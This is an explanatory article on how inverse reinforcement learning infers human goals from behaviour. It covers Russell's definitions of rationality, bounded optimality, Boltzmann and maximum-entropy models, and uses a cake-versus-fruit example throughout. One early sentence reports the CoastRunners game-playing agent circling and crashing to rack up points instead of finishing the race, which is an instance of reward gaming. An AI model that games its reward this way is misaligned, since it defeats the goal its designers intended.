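# The rationality assumption in learning human goals from observed behaviour

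## How a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does

The rationality assumption is what an observer assumes about how well a person's actions serve that person's goals. It became a technical question in artificial intelligence because one way to build a helpful machine is to let it watch people and work out what they want. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The machine receives a record of someone's actions and infers the goals that would explain them. Economists have long done something similar with records of what people buy and choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions and finds the same premise in each: people choose to get as much of what they want as they can, given their beliefs about the results of their actions. Where that premise is false, a machine that relies on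 it can infer the wrong goals and then act on them.

Even a simple preference can be hard to infer from behaviour. For example, a household robot that does the shopping watches a person choose between cake and fruit in the kitchen on ten evenings. The person takes cake on seven evenings and fruit on three. To decide what to buy, the robot has to infer which the person prefers.

### Why a robot would learn goals by watching

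People usually give a machine a goal by writing a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how much the person wants it. In reinforcement learning, the machine then finds the behaviour that collects the most reward by trial and error. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but less well for household tasks. Rawat and Rust repeat an observation by the machine-learning researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues that nobody knows what reward function would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

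Driving has the same problem. Everyone can list things that a good driver does, but a designer has to state exactly how much of one desirable thing is worth giving up for another, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) mentions having to decide how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine for *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that people who are asked what they want from a self-driving car answer "collision avoidance". Cars designed only to avoid collisions drove very slowly and braked so often that passengers felt sick. An incomplete reward function can also produce behaviour that no designer had in mind. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the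 preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a program for the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because it could score higher by going in circles and crashing.

It is often easier to show a robot what to do than to specify it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a robot to learn from a demonstration. The simpler one is behaviour cloning, in which the robot learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each situation without estimating the goal. When the robot later acts on its own, a small error takes it into a situation slightly unlike any that the demonstrator met. It errs more there, and the errors compound until it is in circumstances for which it has no examples. The other way is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the robot first infers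 a reward function and then looks for actions that score well on it.

A learned goal can remain useful when conditions change and copied movements no longer work. In a 2018 experiment described by Rawat and Rust, Justin Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged "ants" and then disabled two of the legs. An ant that had learned by a form of imitation failed completely, while one that trained on a separately recovered reward function developed a new crawling gait. Economists also estimate preferences to predict behaviour under new conditions. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that researchers could not predict the effect of a lower tax from past behaviour alone, so they first had to estimate what buyers wanted. The method also works at scale. In 2024 a team working on Google Maps estimated a reward function for routes from 110 million trips, and recommendations based on it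 improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The same reasoning applies in the kitchen. A robot that only copied the person's choices would put out cake on seven evenings in ten, and would have no basis for choosing the first time the shop had neither cake nor fruit. If it had learned why the person took the cake, it could choose between yoghurt and ice cream. Armstrong and Mindermann give two more reasons to learn a reward function rather than copy a policy. The machine may need to do better than the person it watched, and people may want to inspect what it has learned.

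### The kitchen as a decision process

Most researchers make "what the person wants" precise by describing the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. Most also have a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the kitchen, a state might record which food is in the house and how hungry the person is. The actions are taking cake and taking fruit. Taking the last slice of cake leads to a state without cake. The reward function R(s, a) gives a number to each action a in each state s, and the robot tries to infer those numbers.

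A policy, written π, is a rule that says what a person does, or how likely each action is, in each situation. "Takes cake with probability 0.7 when both are on offer" is a policy. The value of a policy is the reward that it can be expected to collect over time:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

averaged over the ways in which events might turn out. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

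Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner p as the process, with all its errors and biases, that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A flawless planner turns every reward function into an optimal policy, while a forgetful or impulsive planner turns the same reward function into a different policy. The robot can estimate π from enough observed actions, but it cannot observe p or R.

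Ten evenings are a small sample. A person who chose by tossing a coin would take cake on seven or more of them about one time in six. The estimate also assumes that the person followed the same policy on all ten evenings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that nearly all earlier attempts to allow for human error share this premise, which would fail for someone who was still finding out whether they liked the fruit. Even if the robot watched for a year and established that the person does take cake 70 per cent of the time, it would still have to infer R from π.

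A person's goals are harder to infer if the person plans flawlessly. In a Markov decision process, one action is normally better than the rest in each state, and a perfectly rational person would always take it. Rawat and Rust note that a policy that mixes actions therefore generally cannot be optimal. If a person chooses cake on seven evenings and fruit on three, then either the person values them exactly equally, the evenings differed in some way the robot could not see (perhaps the person had eaten a large lunch), or the person does not always do what is best by their own standards. Economists usually choose the second explanation and assume that the person knows things the observer does not. Whichever explanation the robot's designers choose, they are assuming something about the person's rationality.

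### Goal inference as Bayes' rule

The robot's task has a standard form in probability theory. Bayes' rule says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, and here the hypotheses are reward functions:

P(reward given actions) ∝ P(actions given reward) × P(reward)

The last factor, the prior, is how probable each reward function was before the robot observed any behaviour. The left-hand side is how probable each one is afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot calculates the right-hand side for every candidate and scales the results to add up to one.

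The middle factor, P(actions given reward), is where the rationality assumption comes in. It asks how likely these ten evenings would be if the person had a certain reward function, and a reward function alone cannot supply the answer. It puts a number on cake and a number on fruit. How often someone with those numbers ends up holding a plate of cake depends on how that person makes decisions. Any inference from a policy to a reward therefore needs an assumption about how the two are related, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. Armstrong and Mindermann write the dependence out as a sum over planners:

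P(π given R) = Σₚ P(π given R and p) × P(p)

Without P(p), a prior view of how likely each kind of planner is, the quantity on the left is undefined.

Several ordinary explanations fit the seven evenings of cake. The person may prefer cake to fruit, or may want to eat fruit but give in when the cake is in plain view. They may wrongly believe the fruit is gone, or they may not notice it behind the bread bin. The robot should buy more cake only in the first case. In the second, a tin that hides the cake might help, and in the other two the robot only needs to say where the fruit is.

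An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the robot considers only two reward functions, one that ranks cake above fruit and one that ranks fruit above cake, and initially gives each a probability of 50%.

| What the robot assumes about the person | Chance of taking cake, if the person prefers cake | Chance of taking cake, if the person prefers fruit | Probability that the person prefers cake, after 7 evenings of 10 |
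|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the preferred food | 100% | 0% | No answer |
| Takes the preferred food 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 97% |
| Finds cake hard to resist | 95% | 70% | 4% |
| Takes whichever food is nearer, usually the cake | 70% | 70% | 50% |

In the second row, each evening of cake multiplies the odds in favour of cake by 0.7/0.3, and each evening of fruit divides them by the same amount. After each evening of fruit cancels one of cake, four evenings of cake remain, which gives odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. In the third row, the three evenings of fruit affect the result most, because a person who both preferred cake and found it hard to resist would almost never take fruit. The first row has no answer because a person who always took the preferred food could not have produced a mixed record. The record therefore has zero probability under both hypotheses, and the odds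 are undefined.

A longer record would not settle the disagreement between the second and third rows, because a cake-lover who errs 30 per cent of the time and a fruit-lover who succumbs 70 per cent of the time both choose cake on seven evenings in ten in this kitchen. If that proportion held for a thousand evenings, the two robots would become more certain of opposite conclusions. In practice, designers most often use the Boltzmann model, a graded version of the second row's assumption in which better actions are more probable.

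*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) demonstrated such a reversal with a working program. The simulated diner went to a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and to a vegetarian café on the other. A model that made no allowance for temptation concluded that the diner preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the café trip as noise. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. That is close to even odds, and it depends on the prior as well as the data, since the figure rose when the researchers made very noisy choice less probable at the outset. The result does show that a program reasoning correctly from its assumptions can judge the less frequent choice more likely to be the preferred one.

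### The origin of inverse reinforcement learning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, credit him with two of the reasons people still give for pursuing it. One is that a reward function still applies after changes in the environment that would make a learned policy useless. The other is that IRL might supply models of human and animal behaviour, for which reward functions are difficult to specify by hand.

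The first algorithms came two years later. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", and the word "optimal" enters directly into the mathematics. Take the simplest case, in which rewards attach to states and the observed person takes the same action, a₁, in every state. Let Pₐ be the table of probabilities with which action a leads from each state to each other state, and I the identity matrix. The Gradient gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved: the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

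(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who keeps behaving as observed. The factor in front of it compares where the observed action leads with where the alternative leads. So the condition admits only reward functions under which the person could not have done better, in any state, by acting differently. In the kitchen, where the person takes both foods, such a strict test would oddly accept only reward functions that give cake and fruit exactly equal value, because both choices would have to be optimal.

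Two of the three algorithms in the paper require complete knowledge of the policy, and the third works from a finite set of recorded actions. All three also face the problem that several reward functions can fit the behaviour of even a perfectly rational person. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. To choose among reward functions, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb, preferring the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They left imperfect behaviour as an open problem, which is a large one because people seldom perform a task optimally when they demonstrate it.

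Russell later gave inference from behaviour a much larger role. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that machines should not pursue fixed objectives, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He restates the book's three principles in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell calls the formal version an assistance game. It differs from plain IRL because the person knows about the robot and may act partly to teach it. For example, someone in the kitchen might take the fruit while the robot is looking to show it what they want.

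Under the third principle, everything the machine knows about human preferences ultimately comes from what people do, so a mistaken view of how people choose would affect everything else it learned about them. Russell told Quanta Magazine that one of the two main challenges was that "our behavior is so far from being rational" that recovering the preferences behind it could be very hard. How far depends on what "rational" means, and Russell had already distinguished four meanings in a 1997 article, the year before he proposed IRL.

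## Russell's four definitions of rationality

Russell's *Rationality and Intelligence* (*Artificial Intelligence*, volume 94, 1997) is about what researchers in artificial intelligence should try to build. A definition of intelligence helps an engineer only if someone can prove that a particular machine satisfies it, and if such a machine would be worth having. Russell examines four candidates: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality. He argues for bounded optimality, which means running the best program that a given machine can run. Much of the mathematics comes from his earlier work with the computer scientist Devika Subramanian. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they set out the same four definitions and constructed some simple agents that are provably bounded-optimal.

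Russell's article is about how to build a machine that pursues a given goal well. A robot in the kitchen has the reverse problem, because it sees a person's behaviour and has to infer the goal. The definitions are still relevant, since the robot could assume that the person is rational in any of the four senses, and it would draw different conclusions from the same seven evenings of cake under each.

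### What an agent does and what makes it do it

In Russell's framework, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program or a person. He describes it at two levels. The first is the agent function, f, which takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns its action at that moment. It is much like the policy of the person in the kitchen, except that it can depend on the whole history. The action can be "nothing yet" if the agent is still thinking.

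The agent program, l, produces this behaviour when it runs on a machine, M. Russell writes Agent(l, M) for the resulting agent function. The expression includes the machine because the same program acts later on a slower computer, and so behaves differently. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible on M if some program produces it there, and many agent functions are not feasible. Feasibility is stricter than computability, the usual standard in computer science, because it requires a program to give the right output on time, not just eventually.

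Russell compares agents by their expected utility. Let E be the environment, or a range of possible environments with a probability for each, and let U be a utility function, which gives a number to every complete history of events. Then V(f, E, U) is the expected utility of an agent with function f in E. U has the same role as the reward function R in the kitchen example, but it belongs to the designer. It defines the task, and the program need not contain any representation of it.

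Herbert Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), made a similar distinction between what people do and how they come to do it. He calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the person's goals in the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. For given prices and requirements, the substantively rational diet is the same for everyone, but a good procedure for finding it depends on what the searcher can calculate. According to Simon, economists had mostly studied substantive rationality and psychologists procedural rationality, and the two groups seldom read each other's work.

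### Perfect rationality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived. Formally, its agent function is

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E, U)

where "argmax" means the f that makes V as large as possible. Perfect rationality does not require the agent to know everything. Someone who carries an umbrella because of a forecast of rain has acted rationally even if the day stays dry.

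Russell objects that the maximisation covers every conceivable agent function, including those no program could produce. Working out the best action takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. In nontrivial environments, f_opt is usually not feasible on any real machine. Russell and Subramanian use tournament chess as an example. A programmer could write a program that picks the best move by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but it would lose every game on time. A perfectly rational player would take account of the clock as well as the board, but no program can do that and always find the best move.

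People have the same difficulty. Simon reports that expert chess players seldom look at as many as 100 continuations before they move. They rely on a large memory of familiar patterns and stop searching when they find a move that is good enough.

### Calculative rationality

A program is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the action that was right when it began to deliberate. If it ran infinitely fast, it would be perfectly rational. Russell and Subramanian say that artificial intelligence researchers had actually pursued this kind of rationality. Researchers usually followed the view of John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, that they should first design a program that would be correct given unlimited time and only then look for ways to make it faster.

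A calculatively rational agent can find the right decision in principle, but in practice it may find it too late. A calculatively rational chess program chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In a more everyday example from an essay on Edge, a website for writing by scientists, a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if it takes more than a few seconds.

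Calculative rationality also gives engineers no way to compare shortcuts, since any program whose search is cut short to save time fails to meet the definition. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but said they could not prove, that designs built to be calculatively rational may not even be good starting points for finding programs that do well in limited time. Other researchers had proposed keeping environments so simple that a program could finish its calculations before the results were needed, which would make the definition achievable only for machines that never face a hard problem.

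### Metalevel rationality and the regress

An obvious fix is to account for the time that thinking takes and to use that time well. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971. He distinguished perfect rationality, which he called Type I, from Type II, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell calls Type II metalevel rationality and describes an agent that works at two levels. At the object level, the agent thinks about the world, for instance by following a possible chess move a few turns ahead. At the metalevel, it decides which of these thoughts to pursue and when to stop and act. For each decision, a metalevel rational agent finds the combination of thinking and acting that gives the best result, taking into account the time spent thinking.

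Russell spent years on practical versions of this idea. As he explained in *Defining Intelligence* (2017), a program can estimate which computations will improve its decision most quickly and do those first. Chess players do this naturally. There is little point in working out how to win if the opponent answers a good move with a stupid one, because the opponent is unlikely to do that.

But the metalevel's own calculations also take time. Suppose a chess program has to decide whether to spend another second on a knight move. It must estimate how likely that second is to change its choice and how much better the new choice would be, and this estimate could easily take longer than a second. To spend the right amount of time on the estimate, the program would need a third layer to supervise the metalevel, then a fourth to supervise the third, and so on without end. Stopping at any layer means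 assuming that this layer reasons perfectly in no time, which is the original impossible assumption. Russell and Subramanian add that the metalevel problem is often harder than the object-level problem it was meant to help with.

Some object-level problems are exceptions because they are so restricted that a program can solve the metalevel problem in a fixed amount of time, as Eric Horvitz and John Breese noted in 1990. Simple rules, such as a limit on how far a chess program looks ahead, also work well in practice. Russell and Subramanian accept that these rules are useful but see no reason to think they are optimal in any sense.

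### Bounded optimality

Russell's solution is to change what is being optimised. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

where L_M is the set of all programs that machine M can run. Perfect rationality picks the best actions, and metalevel rationality picks the best thinking for each decision. Here the designer picks the best program for the machine and the environment, once, and the program then makes all the decisions.

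Such a program always exists. Russell and Subramanian consider a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which holds about 67 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, and one or more of these must have the best average result under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recalls that he had been looking for a definition of intelligence that would necessarily have a solution.

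Bounded optimality also ends the regress, because V measures how well the whole program does in the world, so any time the program spends deciding what to think about already counts against it. The definition compares programs that have an elaborate metalevel with programs that have none, and selects whichever does best on average. A bounded-optimal program may therefore act badly in a particular situation if avoiding that mistake would hurt its performance more in other situations. Russell even argues that "rational action" makes no sense for a limited agent, because it cannot be obliged to do something it is unable to work out. The sensible question is how the agent should be configured to do best on average.

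Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) had already included limits on computational capacity among the constraints that a theory of choice might have to respect. He later introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the programme of replacing perfect rationality with standards suited to limited agents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which a person searches until an option meets a preset aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian thought satisficing was useful for describing people and organisations, but they found no general method in it for designing an agent. Simon granted that one can describe satisficing as optimisation that takes the required computation into account, but he thought this missed the important change, which was from characterising the best solution to finding workable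 procedures for making reasonable choices. Russell also focuses on procedures, but he still looks for the best one.

### Acting before an unknown deadline

A small example shows why the best program can give poor answers. Suppose a program has two procedures for answering a question. Procedure A takes 1 second and gives an answer worth 0.5 on average. Procedure B takes 4 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.9. The program has to answer when a signal arrives, which is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next 10 seconds. It then gives the best answer it has, and scores nothing if neither procedure has finished.

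Russell and Subramanian calculate the value of a sequence of procedures by adding up one term for each period between the end of one procedure and the end of the next. Each term is the chance that the signal arrives in that period multiplied by the quality of the best answer available then.

| Program | Chance of no answer | Chance of giving A's answer | Chance of giving B's answer | Average score |
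|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.45 |
| B alone | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.54 |
| A, then B | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.65 |

In the last row, the signal has a 40 per cent chance of arriving between one and five seconds after the start, when only A has finished, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving after B has finished too. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. Running A first delays B by a second, which lowers the score by 0.09, but having A's answer available in the meantime raises it by 0.20. Four times in ten, the program gives an answer that it would have improved on with a little more time. No other arrangement of A and B does better on average.

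Russell and Subramanian proved that if the deadline is known, the program should run the best procedure that finishes in time. With 10 seconds guaranteed, it would run B, and with 3 seconds it would run A. If there is no deadline but every second of thinking lowers the score by a fixed amount, it should run the one procedure whose quality is highest after that deduction. When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence can beat any single procedure, though not always. In the paper's example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Running all three in order scores 0.25, the same as running the 5-second procedure alone.

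They also tested the idea on a simulated mail-sorting machine. The machine had to read the postal code on each letter before the next one arrived, and it could not predict when that would be. It could use any of 40 neural networks, with the slower ones more accurate. At the best working speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable. The simulated world is very simple, but the test shows a provably best program for a particular machine, which no one had produced using the other definitions for a task where time matters.

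### The designer's burden

The exact best program for a machine is very hard to find, and it might change with every small change in the hardware. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n, E) be the worst score that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

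V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, or with k times as much memory. The program therefore needs at most a fixed multiple, k, of the computing power to match any other program, however complex the environment becomes. Computer scientists judge ordinary algorithms in much the same way, by how the running time grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors.

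With this extra room, a designer who can build a good program for any known deadline can also handle an unknown one. The designer strings together the programs for deadlines of, say, half a second, 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, doubling each time. On a machine four times as fast, this sequence is never behind a program designed for the true deadline. One factor of two covers rounding the deadline up to the next one on the list, and another covers the time already spent on the shorter programs. In the example with A and B, the sequence runs A twice and then B. On the faster machine, it has A's answer after a quarter of a second and B's after a second and a half.

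Metalevel rationality failed because the agent could not solve the problem of how best to think. Russell considers the objection that bounded optimality only hands that problem to the designer, who must solve in advance everything the agent could not solve at the time. He agrees that it would be surprising if designing agents turned out to be easy. But he replies that the designer has a different problem, because the designer is looking for one program to cover a whole class of environments, while the agent has to deal with a particular one. The difficulty of one problem is no guide to the difficulty of the other. For example, sorting a list of a trillion items takes a great deal of work, but writing a sorting algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor is fairly easy.

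The reply shows that the designer's problem need not be as hard as the agent's, but not that it is manageable. Sorting has a short solution that works for every list, but it is much less clear that acting well in an open-ended world has one.

Russell revised the article for a book chapter in 2016. He still preferred bounded optimality, but added more recent research. In 2012, he, Nick Hay and others had described choosing what to think about as a separate Markov decision process. The states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and the reward is the quality of the final decision minus a penalty for the computation used. This defines metalevel rationality exactly, although the resulting problem can still be too hard to solve. The revision also draws on research into planning at several levels of detail, which lets an agent make a long plan without considering every small movement.

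### What the definitions imply about a person in a kitchen

The consequences for a robot that watches people are inferences from these definitions. Russell does not draw them in the article.

If the person is perfectly rational, every action reveals something about their goals, because nothing else they could have done had a higher expected utility given what they knew. In Simon's account of substantive rationality, such behaviour "depends upon the actor in only a single respect", which is the actor's goals. An observer who knows the person's circumstances therefore only has to infer their goals.

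The deadline example shows how this can mislead the robot. Suppose fruit is worth 0.9 to the person in the kitchen and cake is worth 0.5. The person settles on cake out of habit after 1 second, then switches to fruit after another 4 seconds of thinking about what they would enjoy. Each evening, somebody calls them away at a random moment in the first 6.7 seconds, and they take whichever food they have settled on. On the evenings when they take anything, they take cake about 70 per cent of the time. Habit followed by thought is still the best way to use these two procedures, with an average score of 0.53, against 0.43 for habit alone and 0.36 for thought alone. But a robot that sees them take cake after 3 seconds, and assumes perfect rationality, must conclude that they like cake at least as much as fruit. It mistakes the best answer available at the time for the person's considered preference.

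People produce mixed records like this even when their goal is plain. Simon describes experiments in which people predicted the next symbol in a random sequence of 70 per cent Xs and 30 per cent Os, and received a reward for each correct prediction. Always guessing X would have been right 70 per cent of the time, but almost nobody did that. People looked for patterns and guessed X about as often as it appeared, so they were right only 58 per cent of the time. The experimenters knew what these people wanted because they had set the reward. An observer who saw only the guesses and assumed they were perfectly rational might have concluded that the people liked each symbol to some degree.

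A person who is only calculatively rational would eventually reach the right answer, but the definition puts no limit on what they do if they have to act before then. Their actions in a hard problem with a deadline therefore reveal very little, because almost any action is compatible with almost any goal. The robot could still learn from problems that are easy enough for the person to finish. In the kitchen, the person can quickly decide which food tastes better, but they may pick up the plate before they have worked out whether tonight's cake is worth its effect on their health over the next twenty years.

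Under metalevel rationality, a person may choose poorly because further thought is not worth the effort. Take procedures A and B again, without the deadline, and suppose that each second of thought reduces the value of the result to the person by c. Using A is then worth 0.5 − c and using B is worth 0.9 − 4c, so the person should use A whenever c is more than about 0.13. A robot that sees the hasty choice learns that the improvement B offered was worth less to the person than three more seconds of thought, but not whether the improvement was small or c was high. Someone who takes cake every evening after work might like cake, or might be too tired for comparing the options to be worthwhile.

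Under bounded optimality, a single action doesn't reliably reveal a person's goal, because a program that is best on average can be wrong in any one case. The robot would need to observe choices across many situations and infer which goals would make the whole pattern a good way to act with limited time. In the example of the interrupted fruit-lover, it could record how long the person had before each choice. It would find that they chose cake on the evenings when they had less than 5 seconds and fruit when they had more, which suggests that they prefer fruit but need time for that preference to affect their choice.

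The definition of rationality that an observer assumes can change which goals they infer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with limited memory can reach an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. An observer who assumes perfect rationality would have to explain this cooperation by a goal other than self-interest, such as concern for the other player, while one who allows for limited memory could explain it by self-interest.

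Reading people this way requires knowledge that the robot lacks. Russell's designer has it, because the designer knows the machine and chooses the environments. Simon thought that, outside very simple situations, nobody could predict a person's choice without knowing what information the person has, how they represent it and what procedures they can use. People also may not run the best program for their brains. Russell regards much human behaviour as a result of evolutionary accident, although he also notes that many researchers now reinterpret apparent mistakes as the product of a well-designed program on limited hardware. *Bounded Optimality and Rational Metareasoning in Human Cognition*, a workshop talk, reinterprets several well-known rules of thumb in this way. Even the record of timings in the kitchen has a second explanation. A person who likes cake best when they are in a hurry,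 because it is easy to eat on the way out, would leave exactly the same record.

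## The view that people can be treated as nearly rational

A robot would need to know a great deal about how a person thinks to judge whether that person was running the best program for their brain. Most designers make the much simpler assumption that people usually act on their goals and that their occasional slips are random. A single number, the rationality parameter β, describes how reliably a person chooses what serves their goals. Under this assumption, someone who takes cake on seven evenings out of ten and fruit on the other three prefers cake, and the fruit choices are random errors.

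Few researchers think people are literally nearly rational. They use the assumption because it is simple and has predicted behaviour well, including on more than a hundred million road trips. The observer estimates only one number about how a person chooses, so nearly all the data can go towards finding out what the person wants. A model of systematic biases needs more numbers, and any of them could be wrong. Psychologists have also found that people make much the same assumption when they interpret each other's actions.

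### From perfect choices to random slips

The first IRL algorithms, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, did not allow for mistakes in the observed behaviour. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng avoided part of the problem. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed, with unknown weights. If a learner's behaviour produces the same average amount of every feature as the expert's, it must earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

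In 2006 Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich developed a method that chooses a reward function by looking for one under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. The margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. Where the demonstrations conflict, the method accepts some violations and tries to keep them small. It can therefore cope with a few slips, but it loses information about how often the person makes each choice. In a simple version, someone who chose cake over fruit on seven evenings out of ten and someone who did so on nine would both be assigned the same gap in value between cake and fruit, equal to the required margin. The method also gives no probability for what the person will do next.

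Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced probabilities in 2007. Their model of the person, now known as Boltzmann rationality, is

π(a given s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The left-hand side is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of that action to them, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows if they then act as well as possible. The exponential function, exp, makes each term positive and grows quickly as the value rises. Dividing by the sum over all available actions a′ makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β increases they come closer to always taking the best action. The name comes from physics, where a formula of the same form gives the probability of finding a system at a given energy.

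In this model, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. With β at 1, a person choosing between two options takes the worse one 30 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.85 less, but only about 5 per cent of the time if it is worth 3 less. This fits ordinary experience better than a fixed error rate does. Someone might absent-mindedly pick up the smaller of two slices of cake, but a person with a nut allergy will hardly ever pick up the almond cake.

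### What the cake reveals about β

For two options, the formula reduces to a simple relation between the odds and the difference in value:

P(cake) / P(fruit) = exp(β × (Q(cake) − Q(fruit)))

If the person takes cake 70 per cent of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, so β times the gap in value equals ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The robot learns this product but not β or the gap separately.

| β | Value of cake minus value of fruit | Chance of taking cake | Description of the person |
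|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% | Prefers cake and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 70% | Prefers cake ten times as strongly but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −0.85 | 70% | Prefers fruit but tends to choose the worse option |

The difference between the first two rows is often harmless. Rewards have no natural unit, so if β is the same in every situation, the robot can multiply all the rewards by ten and divide β by ten without changing any prediction or the order of the person's preferences. Designers therefore often set β to 1.

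The difference does matter if β changes from one situation to another. Suppose the person is tired in the evening, with a β of 1, and takes cake over fruit 70 per cent of the time. At breakfast they are alert, with a β of 4, and take yoghurt over fruit 90 per cent of the time. If each food is worth the same to them at both times of day, cake is worth 0.85 more than fruit and yoghurt is worth only ln(9)/4, or 0.55, more than fruit, so they like cake best. A robot that assumed a β of 1 throughout would calculate that yoghurt is worth 2.2 more than fruit and wrongly conclude that the person likes yoghurt best. The scale also matters when the robot must weigh different people's wishes against each other, because a careless person's strong preference can lead to the same choices as a careful person's weak one. Researchers can try to estimate β separately for each kind of evidence, but they need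 more information than the choices themselves.

The ten evenings are also consistent with the third row. Designers exclude it by requiring β to be positive, which implies that the person prefers whichever food they take more often. This is sensible for most choices, but it prevents the model from representing a mistake that someone makes more often than not, such as usually giving in to cake when they would rather have fruit.

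### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

When a person makes several choices in a row, applying the Boltzmann formula to each choice can give equally good options different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. Two of them share their first road and then divide, while the third starts on a different road. A driver who chooses at random between equally good turns will take the third route with a probability of 50 per cent and each of the other two with a probability of 25 per cent.

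Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, corrected this by assigning probabilities to whole routes instead of single turns. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the model match the average features of the observed behaviour. Since many different distributions over routes would do so, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows. It therefore assumes no preferences beyond those needed to match the data. Where actions have certain results, this gives

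P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all routes. Each of the three equally good routes now has a probability of one third. The formula needs no separate β, because making all the reward weights larger has the same effect. In the kitchen, it would give cake a weight of 0.85 relative to fruit.

The result has the Boltzmann form. Ziebart and colleagues derived it from a rule for choosing a probability distribution when the data leave several possible, not from a theory of how people make mistakes. This makes the model attractive to an observer who knows little about human psychology, but the derivation is no evidence that people choose this way.

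The evidence came from GPS records that Ziebart and colleagues collected from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and destination of each trip.

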